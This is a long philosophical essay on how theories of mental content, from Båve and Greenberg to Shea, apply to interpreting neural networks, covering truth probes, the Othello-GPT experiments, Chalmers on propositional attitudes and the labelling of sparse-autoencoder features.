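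### Båve's theory without hedges

In *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, Båve (2019) tries to avoid these hedges. Critics of dispositional theories list things that can prevent a speaker from answering correctly, such as drink, confusion, strange theories and misfiring neurons, and add that the list goes on. The theorist then seems to need either an endless list of exceptions or an unexplained "other things being equal". Båve replies that critics have exaggerated the number and variety of the exceptions. He also thinks the disposition Kripke discussed, to give the sum of any two numbers, is far too demanding. Someone can have the concept of addition and be very bad at adding, just as someone can understand "prime" without being able to tell which numbers are prime. He therefore ties each concept to something so easy to do that little can go wrong.

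His worked example is conjunction. In a first version of the theory, a thinker has this concept just when she has some concept C such that, for any p and q:

1. If she considered inferring p (or q) from p C q for an appropriate length of time, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.
2. If she considered inferring p C q from p and q for an appropriate length of time, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.

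A motivating reason is whatever moves a thinker, whether or not it is a good reason. A logician whose unusual theory leads her to reject one of these inferences has a motivating reason, so her refusal doesn't show that she lacks the concept. The same is true of someone who is convinced that q is false and gives up her belief in p C q instead of inferring q. The conditions cover only inferences the thinker considers, and Båve uses this restriction to deal with propositions too long for anyone to grasp. She never considers inferences involving them, so she never fails to make one she has considered. The conditions still imply that she would make these inferences if she could consider them. Båve accepts this, although a follower of Kripke could ask what makes it true that she would.

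The remaining exceptions are physical breakdowns. A neuron may fail to fire, so that the thinker doesn't draw the conclusion even though she has considered it and has no reason against it. In Båve's final version, she has the concept at a given time if that time falls within a long enough period during which the two conditions hold sufficiently often. If they hold for, say, 97 per cent of a year, she has the concept even during the lapses. Båve doesn't add "unless her brain is malfunctioning", since proper functioning here consists in satisfying the two conditions, and the clause would therefore excuse every failure to satisfy them.

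This makes it vague who has the concept, and Båve thinks it should be vague. Someone who never satisfies the conditions lacks the concept, someone who always does has it, and there are unclear cases in between. K.-Y. Cheng raised the worry that such vagueness might confirm Kripke's scepticism. But a vague boundary is compatible with many clear cases, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there are any.

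Båve's principle is strict because its base condition already allows for lapses. Anyone who meets the condition has the concept, even if their performance is imperfect. The anthropologist's principle also allows for lapses, since it depends on what speakers do most often, but it still fails for "velk". Allowing for lapses prevents exceptions only if the condition includes everything relevant.

It is unclear how far Båve's approach extends. He suggests in a footnote that having the concept of a horse might consist in being ready to believe that something is a horse when one has a perception of the kind associated with horses. A cow on a dark night could produce such a perception, so this readiness alone doesn't determine that the concept is not true of cows. Båve sets aside how a disposition determines what a concept is true of, and refers to Horwich for an answer. His conditions also involve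 beliefs, inferences and reasons, which all have contents. Papic takes from Kripke the requirement that a theory of content should not rely on other states with content. Båve's theory could explain what it is to have one concept, given that a thinker has others, but it would not meet this requirement without an account of those other states.

### Deference to experts

Partly understood concepts are perhaps the best candidates for real exceptions to dispositional principles. *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (Greenberg 2007) starts from Tyler Burge's example of someone who has thoughts about arthritis without fully grasping the concept. Similarly, suppose Ann calls any lively music with a saxophone "jazz". Her dispositions fit a concept of lively saxophone music better than the concept of jazz. But when she says that jazz began in New Orleans, we take her to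 be thinking about jazz. Like "velk", her concept meets the principle's condition for one content but has another.

Theorists often deal with such cases by adding that a thinker may have a concept because she defers to experts who understand it. On one version, deference gives Ann the disposition she seemed to lack, since she would change how she uses "jazz" if she noticed an expert disagreeing. Greenberg objects that the expert may be absent, may not bother to correct her, or may be tired and make a mistake. If none of this happened, Ann would apply "jazz" to jazz and nothing else. But this comes close to the empty claim that she gets it right whenever she has everything she needs to get it right.

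Fodor accepts this version of the proviso and regards experts as instruments that connect a thinker's symbols with the world. His theory requires every other law about what causes Ann's symbol to depend on the law that jazz causes it. Greenberg points out that the dependence doesn't hold. If Ann could no longer recognise the expert, she would lose her connection with jazz, but she would go on applying the word to lively saxophone music.

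Alternatively, deference could be a second way to have a concept, alongside having the right disposition. According to Peacocke, someone who doesn't fully grasp the concept of red can still have thoughts involving it if she is willing to assert sentences containing "red", knows roughly what kind of word it is, and defers to other speakers. Greenberg replies that adding a clause for deference means giving up the idea that having a concept consists in having a certain disposition. That idea was the main reason to believe the theory, and without it there is no obvious reason to add only one clause.

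He thinks that one clause would not be enough in any case. When Newton developed the calculus, he had thoughts about the limits of series, but his best attempts to explain the concept of a limit were confused. Arguably nobody else understood the concept either, so he had no expert to defer to. In another example of Burge's, someone who understands the word "sofa" perfectly well comes to believe that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts. He doesn't defer to people who think sofas are furniture for sitting on, because he thinks they are wrong.

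A defender could deny that Newton had the concept of a limit, and Greenberg allows that our ordinary descriptions of people's thoughts might need reinterpreting. But the defender would need a reason to accept these descriptions when the thinker defers to someone and reject them when he doesn't. A clause added just to cover deference doesn't provide one. The objection would not apply to a principle that explained why deference matters. Greenberg hopes the responsibility view can explain this, since Ann and Newton might both be answerable to standards they aren't disposed to meet.

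The theorist could also leave out the proviso and claim only that people mostly have the concepts that their dispositions fit. This may well be true, but she would still have to explain what is different about Ann.

### Reading correct use off a loose rule

Boghossian's condition of adequacy requires that we be able to read off a word's correct use from whatever gives it its meaning. Suppose all we know about "velk" is that speakers apply it most often to pyrite and that the anthropologist's principle holds for 97 of the 100 nouns. We could be fairly confident that "velk" stands for pyrite, but we would be wrong. The risk of error increases when words occur together. If we choose ten of the nouns at random, the chance that the principle is right about all of them is only about 73 per cent.

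These percentages measure how good our evidence is; "velk" isn't 97 per cent about pyrite. Boghossian's condition concerns what makes the word correct of some stones and not others. The anthropologist's principle doesn't meet this condition, because it implies that speakers were wrong about the four gold stones, when they were wrong about the six pyrite ones.

The base facts as a whole may still meet Boghossian's condition. The goldsmith's tests and speakers' responses to them help settle that "velk" is correct of gold. For the other 97 nouns, frequency of use settles what is correct only when nothing overrides it. If we can say what would override it, we can work out which uses are correct, but we have then replaced the loose rule with a stricter one. If we can't, the base facts may still necessitate one content, as Soames argued in reply to Kripke, even though nobody could work out what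 it is. So someone who insists on the condition can accept a loose rule only as a step towards a better one. Horwich rejects the condition, so he has less reason to look for a replacement.

### Ties and inaccuracy

A rule may also fit loosely because it allows several contents equally well. Shea imagines a device that takes two groups of shapes as input. It cuts each shape into as many pieces as there are shapes in the other group, then joins the pieces in pairs. Suppose the first group has 2 shapes with a total area of 5 square centimetres, and the second has 3 shapes with a total area of 7. The output is 6 shapes with a total area of 12. We can therefore regard the device as multiplying the numbers of shapes or as adding their areas.

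If a rule used only the device's internal workings, the two interpretations would tie. The tie wouldn't be an exception to the rule, because the device has no other content that the rule fails to give it. On Shea's view, how people use the device breaks the tie. It is an adder if they use it to estimate how much ink they need to print the shapes, and a multiplier if they use it to teach children multiplication. Which of these it is affects what counts as a mistake. If the device lost a sliver and produced 6 shapes with a total area of 11, it would be right as a multiplier and wrong as an adder.

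An inaccurate map need not be an exception to the rule that fixes its content. Shea notes that the distances between symbols on a map correspond only roughly to distances on the ground. Suppose that a map with a scale of 1 centimetre to 1 kilometre shows two towns 10 centimetres apart, while the real towns are 10.2 kilometres apart. The map represents the towns as exactly 10 kilometres apart, so it is wrong by about 2 per cent. That may be accurate enough for a hiker but not for a surveyor. The rule that takes centimetres to kilometres must still hold exactly, because if a centimetre stood for only roughly a kilometre, we couldn't say that the map was wrong by 2 per cent.

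A theory that uses rough correspondence to determine what a map represents can still give the wrong result. A badly drawn map of one island might happen to match another island better. If a map represented whatever it matched best, this one would be a fairly good map of the second island. To count it as a bad map of the first, the theory has to use some other fact, such as which island the mapmaker surveyed.

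## How theories of content apply to the internal states of neural networks

An artificial neural network transforms a list of numbers into another list of numbers in a series of steps called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the full list is an activation vector. Training sets the weights that control these transformations, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards, but the activations change with the input. Researchers often look for meaningful directions in activation vectors. A direction is a list of coefficients, one for each activation. We measure how far a vector points along a direction by multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the results. For the vector (2, 1, 4) and the direction (0.5, −1, 1), this gives 1 − 1 + 4 = 4. When interpreters assign a content to a network's internal state, the vehicle is often a direction.

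A probe is a separate, smaller model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. To build one for truth, they might collect true and false statements, record the vector each statement produces, fit a classifier to some of the vectors and test it on the rest. A linear probe can use only weighted sums like the one above, so if it succeeds, it picks out a direction. A nonlinear probe can find more complicated patterns, but it may also perform computations that the network doesn't. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network uses that information.

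In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations while it is processing an input, then let the remaining layers run. For example, they may add a multiple of a direction to the activation vector. If the output changes as it would have if a particular property had changed, this is evidence that later layers respond to this part of the vector as a sign of that property.

### What "this direction represents truth" takes for granted

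Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a series of studies on truth. In 2023 two groups used probes to recover from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly and that a state doesn't count as a belief unless it drives behaviour appropriately. Marks and Tegmark responded with interventions and new datasets.

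The claim that a direction in a network's activations represents truth implies that the direction has a correctness condition: a high value is correct just when the statement is true. Correlations, effects and training history are base facts, and we need a determination principle to derive that condition from them. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) distinguishes assigning an interpretation to a network's vectors from explaining what makes the vectors represent anything and what gives them one content rather than another. It offers a formal theory of the assignments and leaves the explanation open.

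Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model and count it as "on" when its value exceeds some threshold. They test it on 1,000 statements. It matches "the statement is true" in 950 cases and "the statement is widely asserted" in 970. Truth and wide assertion differ for 60 of the statements, which are popular falsehoods and obscure truths. On these, the direction matches wide assertion 40 times and truth 20 times. On the other 940, where truth and wide assertion coincide, it matches neither 10 times. The direction is therefore wrong about 50 statements if it stands for truth but only 30 if it stands for wide assertion.

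If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, the direction stands for wide assertion. But the result depends on the sample. If the researchers add 100 obscure truths for which the direction is on, it matches truth on 1,050 of 1,100 statements and wide assertion on only 970. So the principle must specify which statements count, such as those in the training text or those users will enter. It must also exclude trivial candidates, such as the property of turning this direction on, which matches every time. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, conclude that if representing is just carrying information, a state represents everything it reliably correlates with and we have no principle for identifying misrepresentations. Dretske's stricter notion, indication, doesn't help, because it would rule out misrepresentation, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points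 out. The direction would also indicate neither property, since it matches truth only 95 per cent of the time and wide assertion 97 per cent.

Applying a principle that combines correlation with downstream use requires interventions on the model. Suppose that when researchers turn the direction on for a false statement, the model answers that the statement is true but doesn't change its answer about whether people often say it. This seems to favour truth as the direction's content. However, the model might answer questions about truth by relying on what people say, in which case the direction could stand for wide assertion and have the same effect. Inference provides a better test. If p and "if p then q" are both true, q must be true, but people may widely assert the first two without ever asserting q. If turning the direction on for the first two also turns it on for q, the model is using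 the direction as we would expect if it stood for truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly requires belief-like representations to be coherent, as well as accurate, uniform and used by the model. Even with these results, the principle must specify how to weigh use against correlation when they favour different contents.

If training gives the direction its function and that function determines its content, we have to find out which correlation explains why the direction developed and survived. A model that learned to predict human writing would have benefited from tracking what people assert, including their mistakes, so the direction would probably stand for what is widely asserted. If developers later rewarded answers that experts had checked, and the direction survived because it helped produce them, it might now stand for truth. But if the experts were sometimes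 wrong, "what the experts believe" would match the rewards better than "true". To decide between these contents, we would need records of the training data and scoring, and an estimate of how much worse the model would have scored if each correlation had been weaker. We would also need a rule for assigning content when a model went through several stages of training.

The choice affects how developers can use the direction. Suppose they treat a statement as a possible lie whenever the model asserts it while the direction is off. If the direction represents whether a statement is widely asserted, their detector will tend to flag obscure truths and miss popular falsehoods, even though it classified 95 per cent of the test statements correctly.

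### Harding's conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) was an early attempt to turn philosophical theories of content into tests for language models. It sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property in a given task. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a pattern that represents a sentence's subject as plural must correlate with plural subjects and help the model choose "are" over "is". It must also be able to misrepresent the subject, as it might when the model chooses "is" after "the keys to the cabinet".

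According to Williams and colleagues, Harding also argues that one common method, Iterative Null Space Projection, can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one. The method removes the information that linear probes use to detect a property. In the example above, removing the information a linear probe uses to detect truth would probably also remove most of what it uses to detect wide assertion, because the two agree on 940 of the 1,000 statements. If the model then performed worse, the researchers wouldn't know which content had mattered.

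Later work accepts the conditions about information and use more readily than the one about misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. It also objects to making representation relative to a task, because this makes claims about what a model represents less general. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but that this possibility isn't one of the facts that determine content. This seems right. If a principle assigns "plural subject" to a pattern whenever the pattern occurs, misrepresentation is possible because the pattern can occur with a singular subject.

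The condition about use also needs refining. Baker and colleagues distinguish among information that would be useful, information in a usable format, and information that a system actually uses. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which object someone is looking at, but other parts of the brain must process the signal before a simple decoder could extract that information. Linear probes test whether information is in a usable format, since they show what a simple later step could extract, but only interventions test whether any later step actually uses it.

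### The Othello experiments

The most informative case so far involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a tile can therefore change colour many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "C5, E6". It had eight layers, with an activation vector of 512 numbers for each move. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained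 another version without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of the possible games. That version's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the minimum of 26 per cent on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with at least 25 per cent on the random network. So training had produced information about the board that a nonlinear probe could recover.

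To intervene, the researchers chose a tile and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state, for example black instead of white. They did this from the fourth layer to the last, because later layers would otherwise restore the original state from information in the unaltered activations. They counted an error for each legal move on the altered board that the model failed to predict and each illegal move that it predicted. They tested 1,000 positions that could arise in legal play and 1,000 that could not. Without the intervention, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position in the first set and 2.59 in the second. With the intervention, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

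The impossible positions are evidence against the view that the activations stand only for patterns in the list of moves, such as "the game so far resembles games in which F6 comes next". No legal list of moves leads to these positions, so the training games contained no examples of what comes next, yet the model still predicted the moves that the rules would allow. The intervention also provides a clear case of misrepresentation. Suppose the recorded moves put a white disc on E6 and the altered activations represent a black one. The model's predictions are then wrong for the real game in the way we would expect if it represented E6 as the wrong colour.

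The probe's own errors are harder to interpret, because a wrong result for a tile could mean that the model has misrepresented the tile or that the probe has decoded the model's state incorrectly. Researchers could check whether the model's predictions fit the real board or the board the probe decoded. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the case for a board representation with the example of a creature that calls out legal moves and has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the game board. If we moved a seed and the calls changed to fit, we would have good reason to think the creature was using the grid, and the interventions on the model are equivalent to moving a seed.

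Li and colleagues thought the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear, but later work suggests they were looking for the wrong content. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc there belongs to the player whose turn it is. Some algebra shows why the choice of labels matters. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose a weighted sum am + bt is above a threshold k for black discs and below it for white ones. The two ways of being black require a + b > k and −a − b > k, so k must be negative. The two ways of being white require a − b < k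 and b − a < k, so k must be positive. No threshold can be both, so a linear probe could read m and t from separate directions but not the colour.

Correlation alone doesn't favour "mine" over "black", because anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either from the other. The representation's format and use do favour "mine". The same researchers intervened just by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation vector. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how shifting an empty tile's representation in this direction changes the model's predictions as though the current player had a disc there. This amounts to adding a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn. If the direction has the same content on every turn, that content is "mine". Someone could still insist that it means "black" on black's turns and "white" on white's,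 so the argument relies on the principle that a vehicle keeps its content from one occasion to the next unless we have a reason to think otherwise.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, though probing alone couldn't show that such a small model uses what the probes find. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. They report recovering the board without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

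Similarity between models is good evidence that the original result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't determine content by itself. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this argument about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that large models converge because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. For example, each model may have similar activations for a dog and a wolf but very different ones for a car. Both models could show this pattern whether their activations represented animals or only the appearance of animals, which is the disjunction problem again. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which reported that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches and that much of the reported convergence disappeared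 after controlling for this.

### Whether training can supply functions

Othello-GPT's training scored only its predicted moves, not its representation of the board. A functional theory therefore has to explain how a state inside the model could acquire the function of tracking a tile.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) describes how training works in a fictional credit-scoring system, SmartCredit. After producing an output, the system receives an error score, calculates which small changes to its weights would have lowered that score, and makes those changes. This process repeats many times, so each weight has its value partly because of how it affected earlier errors, much as an animal's heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. A state inside Othello-GPT could acquire a function in the same way. If later layers predicted legal moves by relying on the state's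 match with a tile, and this lowered the error, then training preserved the state because of that match.

Natural selection works on populations whose members vary and reproduce, while training usually adjusts a single network. This difference matters only if functions require reproduction. On Shea's theory, functions can also come from learning from feedback, and Landau and Keren use this to explain how a language model could have representations without having evolved. They note that even Swampman could acquire functions by learning.

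A network can have a swamp counterpart too. Suppose a faulty disk produced, by chance, a file containing the exact weights of the trained Othello-GPT. Probes and interventions would give the same results on both networks. But on a theory that derives functions only from history, the states of the accidental network would represent nothing until it had a history of its own. The states of a deliberate copy would represent something from the start, since people copy a network because the original works. Researchers who accept such a theory can't establish what a network represents from its weights alone, because they also have to know where the weights came from.

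A state's function isn't always obvious from the training history. Some directions may persist through training without helping at all, because they depend on the same weights as directions that do help. The same kind of state may also serve different tasks. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on championship games and measured how much each tile's represented state affected the model's top prediction. In the version trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other tiles mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned to predict good moves. Both versions could represent a tile as "mine", but we would describe the task that gave this state its function differently for each version.

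Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that theories of this kind assume what they should explain. A tree's rings carry information about its age, and learning can produce states that compress statistical patterns in data, but Wu thinks neither is enough for the kind of representation that theories of cognition are about. A state that represents in this sense must stand for something, later processing must be sensitive to what it stands for, and its failures must count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Wu argues that the main philosophical theories explain how a system first comes to have such states only by using concepts that already apply to systems organised to represent things. Dretske's account of learning is one example, since Wu thinks a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator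 only if it already has the relevant causal and functional organisation.

We can describe at least some of this organisation in Othello-GPT without mentioning content. Layers feed into other layers, and a procedure adjusts weights to reduce a number. Wu also distinguishes how representation begins from what determines a representation's content. A determination principle could therefore be correct about which tile a state represents without explaining how representation begins. But if the principle is also supposed to explain why the state represents anything at all, its supporters have to argue that this organisation is enough for representation.

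Wu's requirement about failure is the hardest for Othello-GPT to meet. During training, the model received an error signal about moves but not tiles, and after training it received none. If a failure has to register in the system, the model may not misrepresent tiles in Wu's sense, however well the interventions work. The functional theories of perception don't require failures to register, so on those theories the frog can be wrong about a pellet even if nothing in it registers the mistake.

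People also choose what training rewards. If a network's functions come from its developers' purposes, then its states get their content from those purposes, as thermometer readings do, and the content of the purposes themselves still needs explaining.

### From concepts to propositions and attitudes

The contents discussed so far have been properties, such as being true or belonging to the current player. Chalmers thinks that to understand an AI system, we also need to know its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His goal is thought logging, his term for keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and an 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win.

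Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of content. On an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. On a use principle, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If a unit responds to cats, the information principle suggests that it represents cats. If strengthening the unit makes a system talk about cats or look for them, the use principle supports the same conclusion. Information principles seem to work well for perception but less well for concepts like democracy, and use principles often leave a state's content indeterminate. Theorists therefore increasingly combine the two, as Chalmers does in his own work.

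Propositions are harder to assign than concepts because a list of active concepts doesn't determine how they fit together. The concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Similarly, if a text says that five people each live in a different country, probes might detect all ten names, but there are 120 ways to match the people with the countries. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that addresses this problem in simple cases. They found that when a model links a name with a country, the two activation vectors share values in a particular part of the activation space. A probe for these shared values can therefore recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for a narrow range of propositions, and ordinary probes need separate training for every proposition.

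Meng and colleagues used another method, causal tracing, to locate the activations that have the most effect when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Changing the weights at that point makes the model answer "Rome" and advise people who want to see the tower to fly there. Although these responses make it look as if a belief has changed, the edit may have changed something more limited. Chalmers notes that the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could use that belief to complete either sentence.

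Assigning attitudes is also difficult, because the same proposition can be the content of a belief or a goal. Chalmers points out that a system that believes lenders often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs by comparing activations with the facts, but they can't do this for goals, since a system often has a goal because it hasn't been achieved. For example, a thermostat set to 70 degrees still has that target when the room is at 60.

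The use principle handles goals better. On a standard version, a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. But we then have to assign beliefs and goals together. Suppose an AI agent moves a file into a folder. It might want to hide the file and believe the folder is private, or want people to find the file and believe the folder is public. The action fits both interpretations, so we would need to know what else the agent does, or find independent evidence about its belief or its goal.

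Chalmers avoids arguments about whether AI systems have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. This makes it easier for a system to count as having attitudes, but we still have to explain why its states have the contents they do. He accepts that no complete theory of content exists, but he thinks partial theories may be achievable and that AI systems will be good test cases for them. Researchers can know almost everything about the computation inside a network, which is more than anyone knows about a brain. They are therefore close to the position Kripke's sceptic imagined, with nearly all the internal base facts but no agreed principle for deriving content from them.

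### Contents and principles unlike ours

Some of the relevant base facts may lie outside the network. Swapping the rows and columns of an Othello board, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4, turns every legal game into another legal game. We could therefore interpret Othello-GPT's states and outputs as being about the mirrored tiles, and this would fit the intervention results just as well. For championship games, we can reject this interpretation because the players who recorded "C5" had put a disc on C5. A program generated the random games without any discs, so for these games only the notation that people use favours the ordinary interpretation.

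Cappelen and Dever defend externalism about AI systems, the view that facts outside a system help determine its contents. Suppose an AI system called SmartCredit gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550. This number seems to be an assessment of her creditworthiness because SmartCredit learned from millions of cases that human assessors had already scored. The underlying program isn't enough to give the number that content, since with different training data it might have ended up predicting her politics. But existing externalist theories describe how content depends on the outside world in human terms, such as speakers' intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to generalise these theories by replacing the specifically human parts with something that AI systems can also have. For example, a version of Davidson's theory for machines might replace perception with data input and action with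 data output.

In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider whether such generalisations might fail. They first argue that an AI system might have contents we lack. Suppose people in some community are dying younger, and a system searches medical, weather and traffic records for the reason. It might sort cases by a factor that no human word or phrase picks out. A system that designs its own maps might not use names or predicates at all. Even when a model writes English sentences, they might not mean what they would if we wrote them.

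They then argue that the facts that determine an AI system's contents might also be unlike those that determine ours. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which facts determine a language's contents depends on how its users behave. If we never deferred to experts, for example, experts would not help determine what our words mean.
2. AI systems may differ from people in the relevant ways, since they may have no intentions and take part in no conventions.

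Different facts may determine content in AI systems than in humans. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as an illustration, that what the language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how the Common Crawl archive, a source of its training text, extracts and stores web pages. They add that whether the mechanism is strange is independent of whether the contents are, since an unfamiliar mechanism could produce familiar contents.

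An obvious worry is that this would let anyone assign any content to anything. Someone could claim that a rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says. Cappelen and Dever reply that an economy without money could have a recession, and changes in how people barter might explain it, but everyone's needing a haircut could not, because it has nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, the facts that determine it must be able to produce truth conditions, and the positions of crystals don't seem able to. If a system's contents are too strange for this test, they suggest asking what purpose contents serve. One possibility is that contents let us assess a system's actions and internal changes as rational.

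This reply relies on an account of what having content is, which is what Greenberg asked for. So the possibility of unfamiliar mechanisms doesn't remove the need for a general explanation. That possibility counts against theories that build human psychology into their determination principles, but not against a pluralist theory that explains which principle applies to which system. However, if contents serve a purpose as loosely defined as making sense of a system, several assignments of content may serve it equally well.

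Cappelen and Dever also consider how we could talk about contents we lack. We could stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This would let us refer to the feature, but we would know no more about it than before. To acquire the content ourselves, we would have to use "gloobish" so that it stood for the feature itself, and they doubt we could do this by deferring to a machine as we defer to human experts. Similarly, a researcher who calls a direction "feature 4017" has a name for whatever the direction stands for, but she can't tell from the name when the direction misrepresents an input.

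## Whether feature labels state correctness conditions or rough summaries

Interpreters usually give a feature a label, such as "references to coffee". One natural reading is that the label states the feature's correctness condition, so the network makes a mistake if the feature fires on a passage about tea. Another is that the label only roughly summarizes the passages on which the feature fires, in which case firing on the tea passage doesn't show that the network has made a mistake. Many of the labelled features that researchers discuss come from sparse autoencoders, so we need to know how these work before we can decide between the two readings.

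### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In a language model, a single number in an activation vector tends to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more features than its vectors have numbers. Each feature has its own direction, the directions overlap, and only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to recover these features. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, the standard version works like this:

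1. An encoder takes an activation vector x and calculates a value for each of m features, where m is much larger than the number of entries in x. It sets negative values to zero. A feature fires when its value, z, is above zero.
2. Each feature has a direction, d. A decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds the results to a constant, b. This gives a reconstruction of the original vector, x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ.
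3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero and λ is 0.1. Features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct x exactly with values of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 0.7. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with a value of 5, giving a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A value of 4.95 makes the loss slightly lower, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction loss rises. Some newer versions drop the penalty. One of them, TopK, keeps only the k largest values for each input.

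The loss does not refer to coffee or any other content. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually with a language model, because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands or even millions of them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

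*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to score a label with less computation. In detection, the language model picks out the passages in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, researchers mark some words in each passage, and the model judges whether the feature fires on the marked words. All three scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires, not what the feature does to the network's output.

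### 930 passages out of 1,000

Suppose researchers run a network on 71,240 passages, of which 1,240 are about coffee. One feature fires on 1,000 passages, 930 of them about coffee, and the researchers label it "coffee". The label has two kinds of exception. The feature fires on 70 passages that aren't about coffee, and it fails to fire on 310 coffee passages.

The network may have misrepresented the 70 passages as being about coffee, in which case the label is right. Or the label may be wrong because the feature represents something else that usually occurs with coffee, such as the letters "coff". It may also be that no short label fits exactly, and "coffee" is just the best available summary.

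The count of 930 doesn't favour any of these explanations. A long disjunctive label would fit all 1,000 passages, just as "fly or pellet" fitted every snap of the frog's tongue. Researchers need other tests to decide among the explanations. They can try hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the positive cases but lack the property in the label. For a coffee label, these could be passages about coffins, which share letters with "coffee", or passages about tea, which also mention cups and cafés. Researchers can also look at which words the feature makes more likely, turn the feature off, and collect data of a different kind.

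| Test | The network is making errors | The label is wrong | No short label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | The feature fires mainly on passages that are easy to mistake for coffee | It fires regularly on one kind of negative, such as coffins | It fires on a scattering of unrelated negatives |
| Effects on output | Words about coffee become more likely, even in the 70 passages | Words that fit a different label become more likely | The effects differ from passage to passage |
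| Turning the feature off in one of the 70 | The network stops treating the passage as being about coffee | The network loses whatever the other label describes | There is no consistent change |
| New data | Exceptions increase where coffee is hard to recognise | Exceptions increase where the other property is common | Exceptions increase or decrease unpredictably |

These are expectations, and a single result can mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. So if turning the feature off changes nothing, the network may still normally use it. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because an intervention can show that a part makes a difference without showing what the part does. Suddenly silencing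 one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing because it also disturbs other circuits, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song.

### Coffee and coffins

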